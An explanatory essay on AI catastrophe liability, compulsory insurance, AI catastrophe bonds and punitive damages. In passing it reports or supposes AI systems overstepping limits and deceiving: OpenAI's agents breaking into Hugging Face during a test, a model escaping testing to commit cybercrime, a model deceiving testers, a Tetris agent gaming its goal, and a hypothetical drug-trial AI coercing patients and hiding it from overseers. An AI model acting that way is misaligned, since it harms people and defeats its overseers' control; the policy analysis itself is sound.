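The system's one serious test came in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers had $140 million available and were ready to pay by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families and reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, claims and legal costs had come to about $71 million, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Private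 insurance covered the full amount, so the other reactor owners didn't have to contribute.

A much worse accident would exceed the limit. In 2016 Japan's government put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at ¥21.5 trillion, about $190 billion. Even without the ¥8 trillion for dismantling the plant, that is about seven times what the American system could pay. Congress would then have to decide whether to provide more. Critics regard the limit as an unjustified subsidy, according to the Congressional Research Service (2018), while supporters answer that victims might be paid later or not at all if they had to rely on ordinary lawsuits. Both can be right, because the limit spares operators the cost of the worst accidents and the insurance still pays quickly for smaller ones.

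### Applying it to AI developers

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes applying this structure to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. A statute might define them by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid).

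For these events, a frontier developer's liability would be strict, so victims wouldn't have to prove fault, though the developer could still argue that a victim had wrongfully caused the damage or failed to limit it. Liability would also be exclusive, meaning that the developer alone would owe compensation. A cap would limit the total, and the developer would have to carry insurance.

Suppose an AI agent working for an electricity company shuts down a regional grid. Today the victims might sue the electricity company, the firm that adapted the model and the developer, and each would blame the other two. Under the proposal, only the developer would be liable, and its insurer would pay. Trout assigns liability to developers because they can usually prevent such accidents most cheaply, especially as models work with less supervision. Exclusive liability also makes better use of scarce insurance,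 because if three firms could each be liable for the same $2 billion loss, all three would need cover for it.

The cap is harder to defend. Trout doubts that a limit much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it would only make them do less. But if frontier development is too dangerous at its present scale, they should do less. Insurers also couldn't cover most of the suggested $200 billion. Trout's later study, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that no company has more than $20 billion of property and liability cover.

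A lot would depend on who decides what counts as critical. In 1980 the NRC ruled that even Three Mile Island was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, so the operator kept its legal defences. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 caused no catastrophe, but somebody would have to judge whether it easily could have caused one.

### What insurance could correct

Trout's December 2025 study is longer and more cautious about insurance in general. His employer sells AI insurance and would probably gain from a bigger market. He states that the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supported the research, and that his employer did not fund it.

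Insured developers tend to take less care, a problem known as moral hazard, so insurance can reduce total harm only if the insurer's requirements more than make up for the lost care. Suppose a developer spends $40 million a year on preventing one kind of accident, when $100 million would be best for society. Once insured, it cuts its spending to $25 million. If the insurer's inspections and conditions then raise spending to $70 million, insurance has made the public safer. If the insurer only sends a questionnaire and spending stays at $25 million, the public is worse off than it would have been without insurance.

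In 2024, Trout's first argument for compulsory insurance was that developers couldn't pay for the harm they might do. The later study largely drops this argument, concluding that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could pay a $20 billion liability, though several start-ups might fail. The start-ups' finances have since changed, and Anthropic's cash and short-term investments in mid-2026 would cover that liability more than six times. Trout also guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

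He thinks the race for market share matters more. Customers notice when a chatbot invents facts, so fixing that wins business, but they can't see that a developer has lowered the chance of a rare catastrophe. An insurer that covers every developer doesn't care which of them wins the race, so it can demand the same precautions from all of them.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concedes that an accurate premium doesn't change a solvent company's choice between safety and speed, because it only charges the company in advance for losses it would have borne anyway. The argument for compulsory insurance therefore rests on the other things insurers can do, such as inspecting companies, refusing cover, setting safety rules and paying for research.

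Premiums matter more when founders are overconfident. The company that builds the most powerful system fastest may be the one that most underestimates the danger, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who overvalued the prize most. An optimistic founder can dismiss a small chance of losing billions, but not a $100 million bill every year. Such founders are also the least likely to buy insurance voluntarily, which is why Trout wants to make it compulsory.

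Developers also share a reputation. After Three Mile Island, regulators and the public turned against the whole nuclear industry, not just the plant's owner. When the owner sued the reactor's manufacturer and embarrassing facts about both began to come out, other plant owners pressed them to settle. Trout cites this as evidence that companies will police one another when one accident can hurt them all. It is at least as good evidence that they may protect a shared reputation by keeping the facts from the public.

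### When insurers make their customers safer

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports mixed evidence on whether insurance reduces harm, with more favourable results for large, rare accidents. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution seems to have increased pollution in some cases, while insurance against leaking storage tanks and oil spills seems to have reduced it. In a study of American drivers, those who let their insurer monitor them in the hope of a discount were safer to begin with, and then became 30 percent safer.

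The size of the policy matters because close inspection is expensive. Insurance insiders told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. Insurers can adjust their prices as thousands of small claims come in, but a single disaster might bankrupt them, so they have to study how it could happen before it does.

Trout puts most weight on who owns the insurer. The members of a mutual insurer own it, so they keep the savings when losses fall. The nuclear industry's mutual is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the only company that now sells the $1.06 billion of clean-up insurance that operators must carry for their own sites. To buy a NEIL policy, an operator must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up after Three Mile Island to inspect its plants. The institute's findings affect NEIL's premiums. The institute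 once took warnings that a plant's managers had ignored to the owner's board and the NRC. The company's two top executives then lost their jobs.

Liability cover for harm to the public comes from a different body, American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of investor-owned companies. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums to their findings. It was already insuring the industry when the Three Mile Island accident happened, which Trout takes as a sign that mutuals work better. But the mutual and the inspection body came after the accident, when every operator was frightened and the NRC was watching closely, so it is hard to tell how much of the later improvement was due to mutual ownership.

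### A narrow mandate

An insurance requirement could easily do nothing useful. Trout contrasts the one he wants with one he expects to fail.

| | Likely to fail | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| Losses | A wide range, including small product accidents | Named catastrophic risks, which the insurer may not exclude |
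| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Accepted insurers | Almost any, including pure captives | Only insurers with a high financial rating, and no pure captives |

A pure captive insures only the company that owns it. If Google could meet the requirement by paying premiums to its own subsidiary, it would still carry all its own risk, and the subsidiary would have little reason to question the parent's judgment. Smaller developers would suffer too, because any shared pool would lack the largest customers.

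Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover at a yearly premium of 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit. He expects almost no insurer to sell a policy much above $500 million. At 8 percent, a $2 billion policy would cost $160 million a year. American Nuclear Insurers charges about $1.1 million, or 0.2 percent of the limit, for $500 million of cover at a site with one reactor.

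If half the AI premium went to claims, a rate of 8 percent would cover a full $2 billion loss about once every 25 years for each developer, or once every five years across five developers. The rate doesn't necessarily mean insurers expect losses that often, since they usually charge extra when they can't estimate a risk, and they have almost no information about this one.

Since the market wouldn't supply this cover, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recommends that governments encourage developers to form their own mutual, which would return any surplus to them. If developers didn't form one, governments would force insurance companies to share the risk through a joint underwriting association, which would charge more.

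A mutual with five members would be fragile. If each paid $160 million a year, it would collect $800 million, so a $2 billion claim in the first year would leave it $1.2 billion short. The members could promise to pay more after a disaster, as reactor owners do, but each would have to promise $3 billion to match the $15 billion that the owners of 95 reactors provide. The richest developers could afford that. A smaller one might reasonably object to guaranteeing the conduct of four bigger rivals.

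### Insurers' record with rare disasters

Trout looked at how insurers had priced four kinds of catastrophe, partly by comparing the claims they paid with the premiums they collected. Insurers usually aim to pay out 40 to 60 percent of premiums.

Cyber insurers did well by this measure. In 2017 the WannaCry attack caused about $60 million of insured losses and the NotPetya attack about $3 billion, but American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 percent of premiums. In 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed computers around the world and caused up to $1.5 billion of insured losses, but premiums hardly moved.

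The 2017 result is less impressive than it looks. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion for NotPetya under its property policies, and the insurers behind those policies hadn't expected to pay for a cyberattack. Cyber policies also exclude or tightly limit many catastrophes. Payouts then rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout blames on the pandemic. Ransomware is at least as plausible a cause, and cyber insurers had every reason to anticipate it.

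Life insurers had modelled epidemics for years and coped fairly well with Covid-19, but insurers covering businesses for interrupted trade hadn't considered long lockdowns and lost heavily.

Nuclear cover has been profitable, and Trout counts it as a success. The average site pays about $1.5 million a year, according to the NRC, so the country's 54 sites together pay about $81 million. That would fund a full $500 million loss about every six years, and Three Mile Island is the country's only major accident so far. Insurers have clearly charged enough to cover their losses, but one accident is too little evidence to tell whether they charged the right amount.

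Insurance failed worst on terrorism. Insurers had barely considered an attack on the scale of 11 September 2001, and afterwards many stopped offering affordable terrorism cover until the federal government agreed to share the losses.

The study concludes that insurers handle a danger tolerably well once they have recognised it, even if its probability is very uncertain, but fail badly when they haven't thought of it. Trout adds that governments and markets didn't foresee the 2001 attacks or the lockdowns either. He suggests requiring an AI insurer to search systematically for new threats, some of which are foreseeable. In December 2025, one of his examples was a model that escapes during testing and commits serious cybercrimes, and within eight months OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test. But an insurer that had thought of such an attack in advance still wouldn't have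 known whether to expect one once a year or once a century.

### The case against insurers as regulators

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that competition undermines insurers' efforts to prevent losses. If an insurer spends $10 million finding a way to halve its customers' accidents, a competitor can offer those safer customers a lower premium without having paid for the research. Each insurer does better by waiting for another to pay, so insurers free-ride on each other's prevention work just as developers free-ride on each other's safety research.

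In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff draw lessons for AI from cyber insurance. Their most serious objection is that liability insurers want to reduce successful claims, which is not the same as reducing harm. After a data breach, a cyber insurer often helps its customer hire a lawyer, who may discourage investigators from writing down what went wrong because victims could use the report in court. The company then pays less in damages, but other companies learn nothing from the breach. A lawyer could give the same advice to a frontier developer that discovered its model had been deceiving testers.

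Cyber insurers also did not become good at telling careful companies from careless ones. They set premiums largely by facts that are easy to check, such as a company's size and industry, so the premiums do little to reward better security. Old claims are also a poor guide to new ones because attackers change their methods. AI changes faster, and most people who understand frontier models work for the developers. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers facing the risk of AI catastrophes to add so many exclusions that the cover would be worth little.

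Other kinds of insurance have similar failures. Insurers that cover employers against discrimination claims have concentrated on teaching them to avoid lawsuits. Insurers of company directors often do little to prevent misconduct. One American study found that wider car insurance coverage led to more road deaths.

Nuclear power is a poor answer to these objections because it offered unusually good conditions that an AI insurer would start without. Reactors change slowly, engineers broadly understand how they fail, and the NRC can take away an operator's licence. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* itself reports the view that the industry polices itself well partly because it fears stricter regulation.

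### Trout's replies

Trout accepts that insurers will struggle to price the risk of one developer's technology relative to another's, but says a government agency would too. A mutual insurer could borrow engineers from its members. Insurers can also make cover conditional on precautions without knowing exactly how much each reduces risk, as cyber insurers do when they require a second login step besides a password. An AI insurer might require defences against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or document hijack a model.

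He adds that even a crude premium would discourage developers from expanding too fast. If doubling its number of agents also doubled a developer's premium, the developer would have to count some of the extra risk as a cost. This is probably true, but a premium that depends only on scale is close to a tax on revenue or compute, collected by an insurer. An insurer is more useful than a tax collector only if it inspects developers and sets conditions on their coverage.

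On lobbying, Trout replies that lawyers for injured people balance lawyers for insurers, that courts tend to award more when a defendant is insured, and that a study of the American liability reforms of the 1970s and 1980s found little sign of insurers' influence. That study's finding doesn't apply well to his own plan, because a mutual owned by the few richest AI companies would have their political influence as well as an insurer's interest in limiting liability.

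He responds to the worry that private rules would displace public ones by arguing that insurers sometimes help bring about regulation. American car insurers, for example, lobbied to make airbags compulsory. He admits that the question needs its own paper, and Trout had already written in 2024 that insurance can't fully replace regulation. A legislature could meet much of the objection by both requiring insurance and setting direct rules, though insurance would then be a weaker reason to postpone those rules.

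### Paying for shared safety research

A mutual deals better with the free-riding that Abraham and Schwarcz describe. Suppose a research project costs $50 million and would reduce the expected losses of each of five developers by $20 million. No developer would pay for it alone. A mutual covering all five would save $100 million, so it should fund the project, and compulsory membership stops any developer from benefiting without sharing the cost.

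A tenth of the mutual's $800 million in annual premiums would fund $80 million of research a year, close to IFP's estimate of what CAISI, the federal testing center, needs. Unlike the revenue from most of the AI taxes proposed in Congress, this money would go to safety because the payers stand to gain from it.

The mutual would still spend too little on the worst dangers, because its policies cover losses only up to $2 billion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* also expects insurers to ignore speculative new ways of building AI that are unrelated to their customers' present products, and to be more likely to support tests of dangerous capabilities and methods of controlling models that nobody fully trusts. Rivals might also withhold results with commercial value, although car insurers have run a joint crash-testing institute for decades.

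### What a state backstop does to incentives

Governments tend to help after a disaster whether or not they have promised to. Developers that expect this help have less reason to be careful, which economists call charity hazard. An explicit state backstop, in which the government covers losses above the limit of private insurance, can reduce or worsen this problem depending on what the government charges for the cover.

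Suppose private insurance pays the first $2 billion of a possible $50 billion disaster and the state pays the rest. Suppose also that a precaution costing $50 million a year would cut the yearly chance of the disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. It would reduce the expected loss by $250 million a year, but only $10 million of that saving would go to the private insurer. If state cover is free, neither the insurer nor the developer has a financial reason to pay for the precaution. If the state charges the developer a premium equal to the state's own expected loss, the precaution saves the developer another $240 million a year, far more than it costs.

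Governments rarely charge for insurance according to risk. The American flood insurance programme has struggled to set adequate prices. The federal terrorism programme collects money only after an attack, and there is evidence that insurers became less careful under it than under comparable programmes abroad. Under Price-Anderson, the federal government originally promised to pay for damage beyond the private cover in return for an essentially flat fee. Congress gradually replaced that promise with payments by reactor owners. The federal fund for oil spills gets most of its income from a fixed tax on each barrel, so a careful oil company pays as much per barrel as a careless one. Trout considers funds like this the worst arrangement for incentives unless they are accompanied by strict regulation.

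The one benefit of free or cheap state cover has been to persuade private insurers to cover nuclear accidents and terrorism at all, because they knew the most they could lose. A government could offer AI insurers the same assurance and charge developers according to their risk, but officials would then need to tell, for example, whether a developer's precaution had cut the chance of disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Trout suggests prediction markets, where people bet on future events, might help set the price, but says they need considerable work first.

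## Catastrophe bonds for AI

Investors, like governments, could provide money for losses above what private insurers will cover. Insurers have used catastrophe bonds since the 1990s to raise money from investors before a disaster, mostly for hurricanes and earthquakes. Moreira Tomei and colleagues suggested in January 2025 that the same could be done for AI, and two detailed proposals followed in 2026.

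### How an ordinary catastrophe bond works

In April 2026 Olympus Insurance, which insures property in Florida, obtained $120 million of hurricane protection from investors through a catastrophe bond. Olympus is the bond's sponsor, the company it protects. A separate company in Bermuda, Abacab Re, sold the bond and holds the investors' $120 million as collateral, so the money should be safe even if Olympus goes bankrupt.

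Olympus pays 6.25 percent a year, or $7.5 million, for three years of protection. Investors receive this payment, called the coupon, and normally also whatever the collateral earns in safe assets such as Treasury bills. The trigger is a named storm that costs Olympus more than an agreed amount. If one strikes, Abacab Re pays Olympus out of the collateral and the investors lose that money. Otherwise they get their $120 million back at the end.

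Olympus's bond pays according to the insurer's actual losses. Other bonds have a parametric trigger, which depends on a measurement such as wind speed. They pay faster, but a storm with modest winds could flood thousands of homes without triggering a payout. This mismatch between payout and loss is called basis risk.

Investors like catastrophe bonds partly because hurricanes have nothing to do with the stock market. In early 2026 the bonds earned about 6.5 percentage points above the Treasury rate, and the catastrophe bond market was on course to reach $70 billion that year, according to Bloomberg's *Hedge Fund Fermat Calls Surge in Cat-Bond Sales Breathtaking* (2026).

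The main drawback of catastrophe bonds is that every dollar of cover needs a dollar of collateral, whereas an insurer can promise the same dollar to several clients who are unlikely to claim at once. The collateral requirement makes the bonds expensive, and they supply only about 0.5 percent of cyber cover, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026). The drawback matters less for AI, because clients who all rely on one model could claim at once, so their insurer needs to hold nearly the full sum anyway.

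### The AI Frontiers proposal

Reti and Weil (2026) set out the better-known plan in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, published in AI Frontiers. Frontier developers would sponsor the bonds, and hedge funds and similar investors would supply the collateral. If a defined AI disaster occurred, the collateral would be used to pay for the damage. Reti's AI Frontiers profile lists him as head of Exona Lab, a start-up working on measuring AI risk, so his company could gain from such a market.

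They calculate the coupon as

coupon = expected loss × (1 + risk multiple)

Here, the expected loss is a yearly share of the collateral, and the risk multiple compensates investors for uncertainty. With an expected loss of 2 percent and a multiple of 4 to 6, the coupon is 10 to 14 percent. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the combined $50 million would support $357 million to $500 million of cover.

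In the catastrophe bond market, the multiple is usually the whole coupon divided by the expected loss, so multiples of 4 to 6 would give a coupon of 8 to 12 percent, and the same $50 million would support $417 million to $625 million. The proposal's formula adds the expected loss on top of that coupon, so investors would receive five to seven times what they expect to lose.

This protection is expensive. For $500 million of cover with an expected loss of 2 percent, developers would pay $50 million a year and get back an average of $10 million a year. The cover would also be only half the $1 billion of damage that can make an incident catastrophic under New York's law.

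### Where the 2 percent comes from

Reti and Weil call the 2 percent an estimate and show no calculation for it. It could mean a disaster that uses up all the collateral about once in 50 years, or one that uses up half about once in 25 years. The table uses their formula and the $50 million, and changes only the expected loss.

| Expected loss per year | Coupon | Cover that $50 million a year supports |
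|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5–3.5% | $1.4–2 billion |
| 2% | 10–14% | $357–500 million |
| 8% | 40–56% | $89–125 million |

No record of past losses rules out either end of this range. At 8 percent the bonds would make no sense, because a developer would pay the full value of its cover in about two years and could save the money instead.

Reti and Weil argue that even a failed sale would suggest that the risk is higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But a bond's price mixes the expected loss with investors' uncertainty about it. Under their formula, a coupon of 12 percent could mean an expected loss of 1 percent and a multiple of 11, or an expected loss of 4 percent and a multiple of 2. A sale might also fail because investors don't understand the contract. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* is sceptical for a similar reason. Developers know far more than bond buyers do, so someone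 would have to do a costly risk assessment before any sale.

### The Catastrophic Risk Index

Each developer would pay a coupon made up of a base rate and a surcharge. The surcharge would depend on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent rating of the developer's safety practices. Safer developers would pay less, just as companies with good credit ratings pay less to borrow. METR, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute already run tests that the index could use, and an industry consortium or standards body would combine the results. Developers would have to publish measures of their risk and allow outside audits.

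Prices already reward safety in other fields. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that nuclear insurers have varied their premiums by up to about 40 percent based on engineers' safety reports. North Carolina issued a $600 million catastrophe bond in 2025 that was designed partly to reward homeowners for installing wind-resistant roofs, according to Bloomberg. But tests of AI safety are much less reliable than roof inspections.

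The proposal contains no formula for the index and no figure for the surcharge. If the surcharge moved the coupon between 10 and 14 percent and each developer had $100 million of cover, the riskiest developer would pay $14 million a year and the safest $10 million. A developer could therefore save at most $4 million a year by becoming safer.

Reti and Weil say, without giving a source, that frontier developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on safety research and compliance. The $4 million saving would be 2 percent of a $200 million budget, and it is negligible next to capital spending. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites a projection that technology companies will spend about $400 billion a year on AI infrastructure, which is probably too low by now. At that rate, the companies together spend $4 million about every five minutes, and an amount equal to the full $50 million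 in coupons in a little over an hour.

A saving that small might persuade a developer to fix a security weakness if the fix were cheap, but not to delay a model's release. But Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. If each of the five developers had $1 billion of cover, the same gap in coupons would be worth $40 million a year, enough to pay for a respectable research team. Developers would be unlikely to buy that much cover voluntarily at five to seven times its expected payout, so the incentive depends mostly on regulators making the cover a condition of a licence, which Reti and Weil suggest they could do.

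A published safety rating could also influence customers and shareholders, perhaps more than the coupon would, and publishing one wouldn't require a bond. The coupons go to investors, so the audits behind the index are the only safety work the scheme would directly pay for.

### What would release the money

A bond with a court-based trigger would pay out when a judge or jury awards damages. Suppose an AI agent disables a hospital group's computers, patients sue, and a court orders the developer to pay $300 million. The payout would closely match the harm, but the case might take six years, and until it ended the patients would go unpaid and the investors couldn't get their money back. The contract would also have to specify whether an out-of-court settlement counts. If it does, the developer could agree to a generous settlement because the investors' money would fund it.

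A bond that pays when a measured event occurs could release money within days. Reti and Weil give the example of an AI that gains access, on its own, to more than a set amount of resources. The weakness is basis risk, the chance that the payout won't match the damage. A bond that paid whenever 100 agents broke into another company's systems would have paid out after the attack on Hugging Face, regardless of the damage. If the trigger were a 12-hour outage, the bond would pay nothing for a model that stayed online and recommended wrong drug doses for three months.

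Even a measurement that looks simple, such as the amount of resources an AI controls, can be hard to define. A reader commenting on the proposal at AI Frontiers asked what "control" means if the resources are held in a fund in the name of a person who obeys the AI.

A bond with an industry-wide trigger would pay out once AI had caused, say, $5 billion of losses in a year across all companies. This avoids having to prove which developer was responsible, but someone would still have to decide which losses AI had caused. If ransomware losses rose by $6 billion while criminals were adopting AI, the whole payout could depend on how much of the rise an official attributed to AI. Sharing coverage among developers would also weaken each one's incentive to be careful. Reti and Weil reply that coupons linked to the index would partly correct this, though the likely savings are small.

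They think a combination may work best at first. A measured event would move the collateral into escrow, and the final payment would follow once a court confirms the developer's liability. This would secure the money early, but victims would still have to wait for the court's ruling.

The World Bank's pandemic bonds show how cautious triggers can delay or prevent payouts. The bank sold $320 million of them in 2017 to get money quickly to poor countries during an epidemic. The investors' money could be released only after at least 12 weeks had passed from the start of an outbreak and deaths had reached set levels in more than one country. An Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of Congo killed more than 2,200 people between 2018 and 2020, but the investors' money was not released because almost all the deaths were in one country. Covid-19 met the conditions only at the end of March 2020,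 when the virus had already spread around the world. The bonds and some related contracts then paid about $196 million to 64 countries, an average of roughly $3 million each.

The bonds paid as written, but critics complained that the terms protected investors better than patients. Looser terms would have cost more, because investors demand a higher coupon when they expect to lose money more often. AI bonds face the same trade-off with less time to pay out, since a cyberattack could do most of its damage within days.

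### Letting developers write the trigger

In their article *AI Risk Bonds* (Cambridge University Press, 2026), Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini propose that each developer define the event that triggers its own bond. They argue that an official list of triggers would soon be out of date, because nobody can foresee every way an AI system might fail. If the event occurred, the investors' money would go directly to the victims.

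They have in mind failures of today's systems, such as specification gaming, where a system follows the letter of its instructions but defeats their purpose. For example, a Tetris-playing agent paused the game indefinitely to avoid losing. Another such failure is sustained hallucination, where a system keeps giving false answers with confidence. Auditors would rate the developer and its bond's trigger, and investors would demand a higher return if the trigger was badly written.

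The formal model has a single investor with one unit of money. A safe asset returns r, including the original money, so r = 1.04 means interest of 4 percent. The AI bond returns R, unless the AI system's effect on the world falls to a threshold τ or below, in which case the investor loses everything. The investor believes that the effect has an average of μ and a spread governed by s, and that it follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped. The chance of losing the money is then

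p = 1 / (1 + e^((μ − τ)/s))

The investor dislikes risk, to a degree given by a, and gets utility 1 − e^(−aw) from wealth w. Competition pushes R to the point where the bond and the safe asset are equally attractive:

(1 − p)(1 − e^(−aR)) = 1 − e^(−ar)

Papyshev and colleagues show from this that R falls when μ rises, so a developer can raise money more cheaply by making its system safer. They also show that R falls when s falls, provided that μ is above the threshold, so a developer gains by making its system more predictable or explaining it better.

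Suppose r is 1.04, a is 1, the trigger is $100 million of harm, μ is zero and s is $25 million. The investor then estimates a 1.8 percent chance of loss and wants a return 3.4 percentage points above that of the safe asset. If better disclosure lowers s to $20 million, the estimated chance of loss falls to 0.7 percent and the extra return falls to 1.2 percentage points.

The mathematics is sound, but the model treats the trigger as fixed, although the proposal is distinctive in letting developers choose it. If the developer in the example raises the trigger from $100 million of harm to $200 million, the chance of a payout falls to about 0.03 percent and the extra return investors demand falls to less than a tenth of a percentage point. Papyshev and colleagues expect investors to demand more when a trigger is too narrow. In their model, however, investors demand less, because a bond that almost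 never pays victims is a very safe investment. Investors have good reason to demand a higher return for vague wording, which could cost them money unexpectedly, but not for a trigger that is clear and useless. A regulator could set minimum terms, but that would bring back the kind of official list that the proposal was meant to avoid.

Investors also probably couldn't judge the odds. If a bond paid when a model gave false answers to more than 2 percent of medical questions for 30 days, an investor would want to know who picks the questions, who decides which answers are false, and how close the model has already come to 2 percent. The developer would know most of this before anyone else. Papyshev and colleagues accept that auditors can't predict unpredictable behaviour and would have them certify only that the developer manages its risks well. That certificate wouldn't give investors p, the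 number they need. Having a neutral body assign the auditors in rotation, as they suggest, would make the ratings more honest but still wouldn't provide p.

Some present-day failures are too common for this kind of bond. Chatbots, for example, give false answers every day. With the numbers above, no return would attract the investor once the chance of loss passed about 35 percent.

Papyshev and colleagues also ask why a developer shouldn't just insure itself, given that the bond is fully collateralised and doesn't pool risks. They answer that the collateral would still be available when an insurer might be insolvent. But a developer could put its own cash in escrow and give victims the same guarantee without paying investors a coupon. A bond adds scrutiny by outsiders who could lose money, which is valuable only if they can understand what they are buying.

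### Finding investors

AI bonds would lack one of the main attractions of hurricane bonds, since an AI disaster would probably also hit technology shares. Since ChatGPT's launch, the leading AI companies have accounted for about three-quarters of the returns on the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Many pension funds therefore already have a lot to lose from such a disaster.

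Reti and Weil acknowledge the problem and reply that investors could also bet against technology shares. Suppose an investor holds $10 million of AI bonds and expects a disaster to cut share prices by 30 percent. The investor would have to bet against $33 million of shares to recover the full $10 million. If there is no disaster and the shares rise by 20 percent, that bet loses $6.7 million, far more than the $1 million to $1.4 million coupon. Options could limit the loss for a fee. Some hedge funds might accept these terms, but they would want a higher coupon to cover the cost.

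A more basic objection is the shortage of data, which an August 2026 article in AI Frontiers calls the core challenge of insuring AI. Reti and Weil would start with small, custom-made bonds and rely on independent audits until the index and triggers have a track record.

Cyber bonds give them some support, because investors buy these bonds despite having only a short record of past losses. The investment manager Man Group, quoted by the trade publication Artemis, says funds that hold the bonds earn higher returns to compensate for the uncertainty. But most cyber bonds cover only a single major event whose losses pass a high threshold, according to *Catalysing Cyber Risk Transfer to Capital Markets* (Pain, 2024), written for the Geneva Association, an insurance research body.

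These bonds may already carry some AI risk, since an attack carried out with AI could trigger a bond that wasn't written with AI in mind. Man Group thinks the high thresholds for a payout should protect investors even when models as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos become widely available, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe bonds and insurance-linked securities news* (2026). But those thresholds would also leave insurers without a payout if AI led to a thousand separate medium-sized attacks.

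No catastrophe bond covering the behaviour of AI systems appears to have reached the market by late 2026. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) found none in May and attributed this to the lack of an accepted parametric trigger, since payouts tied to an outage or the withdrawal of a model may not match insurers' losses. In October Brad Adderley, a lawyer who works on catastrophe bonds, said in Mondaq's *Commingling Of Risks* (2026) that sponsors were combining familiar risks, such as property and cyber, rather than adding new ones. He had worked on four or five investment vehicles for liability risks the year before, but only two came to market. He blamed this partly on uncertainty about the worst possible losses, and that uncertainty would be even greater for AI.

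The first catastrophe bonds for AI will probably cover data centres. Singh's *Why insurers are turning to hedge funds* reports that insurers are considering bonds that would provide up to $1 billion of cover, mainly against natural disasters. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *Ex-Credit Suisse Team Plans $1 Billion Fund for Data Center Risk* reported that an executive at the broker Aon expected the first to appear within a year. Such a bond would pay if a hurricane wrecked a building full of AI chips, but not if a model running on those chips caused a disaster.

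## Charging developers for harm that could never be paid for

Neither catastrophe bonds nor insurance policies put a price on losses above their limits, and nobody could pay for the largest losses. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who co-wrote the bond proposal in AI Frontiers, has a separate plan for charging developers for those losses.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large to compensate. If humanity went extinct, nobody could sue. A smaller disaster might leave survivors but no working courts, or courts that could do no more than bankrupt the developer. At the usual $10 million per death, a model that killed a million people would cause $10 trillion of harm. That is five times Anthropic's value if investors price it at roughly $2 trillion when it sells shares,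 as they may do according to a press report cited in Common Dreams.

A developer can therefore take a bet that is good for itself and bad for everyone else. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil imagined a system with a 50 percent chance of earning $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The developer expects to gain $50 billion. If each of 8 billion lives is valued at $10 million, the expected harm is $80 billion.

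### Punitive damages for near misses

Compensatory damages repay victims for what they lost. Courts sometimes add punitive damages, usually to punish malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would use punitive damages when an AI system caused a small accident in a way that suggested it could have caused a far larger one. The developer would pay for the small accident and for the expected cost of the larger one.

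Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives the example of an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough willing patients, so it deceives or coerces people into joining and hides this from its overseers. A hundred of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, so each of the hundred patients receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

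Some injuries are better warnings of catastrophe than others, and the formula in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) allows for this. One plaintiff's punitive damages are

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm that nobody could compensate, judged by what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or deployed the system. CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the system. EP is an elasticity that measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. It is 1 if halving the risk of that injury also halves the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by only 10 percent. EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

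Suppose the drug-trial system also makes billing errors that cost other people $10 million. The errors have an elasticity of 0.2 and the deception has an elasticity of 1, so the average is 0.6. Of the $2 billion in punitive damages, the deceived patients would share about $1.67 billion and the victims of the billing errors about $333 million. If the developer eliminated the billing errors without making a catastrophe less likely, it would pay less compensation but still owe the $2 billion.

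The size of the award depends on how CT is defined. The formula uses the harm expected in advance, but Weil also describes CT as the harm the system has actually done, and the drug-trial example uses actual harm. Suppose the deception had only a 10 percent chance of happening. If CT is actual harm, the $2 billion award would cost the developer $200 million on average, a tenth of the risk it created. If CT is expected harm, it falls to $1 million, the award rises to $20 billion, and the average cost is $2 billion, which equals the risk. To use expected harm, a jury would also have to estimate how likely the warning accident was.

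### When the bill exceeds the company's worth

Even tiny probabilities of extinction produce enormous bills. The table again uses 8 billion deaths at $10 million each, and assumes that some warning accident was certain to happen.

| Chance of extinction | Added damages |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | $80 million |
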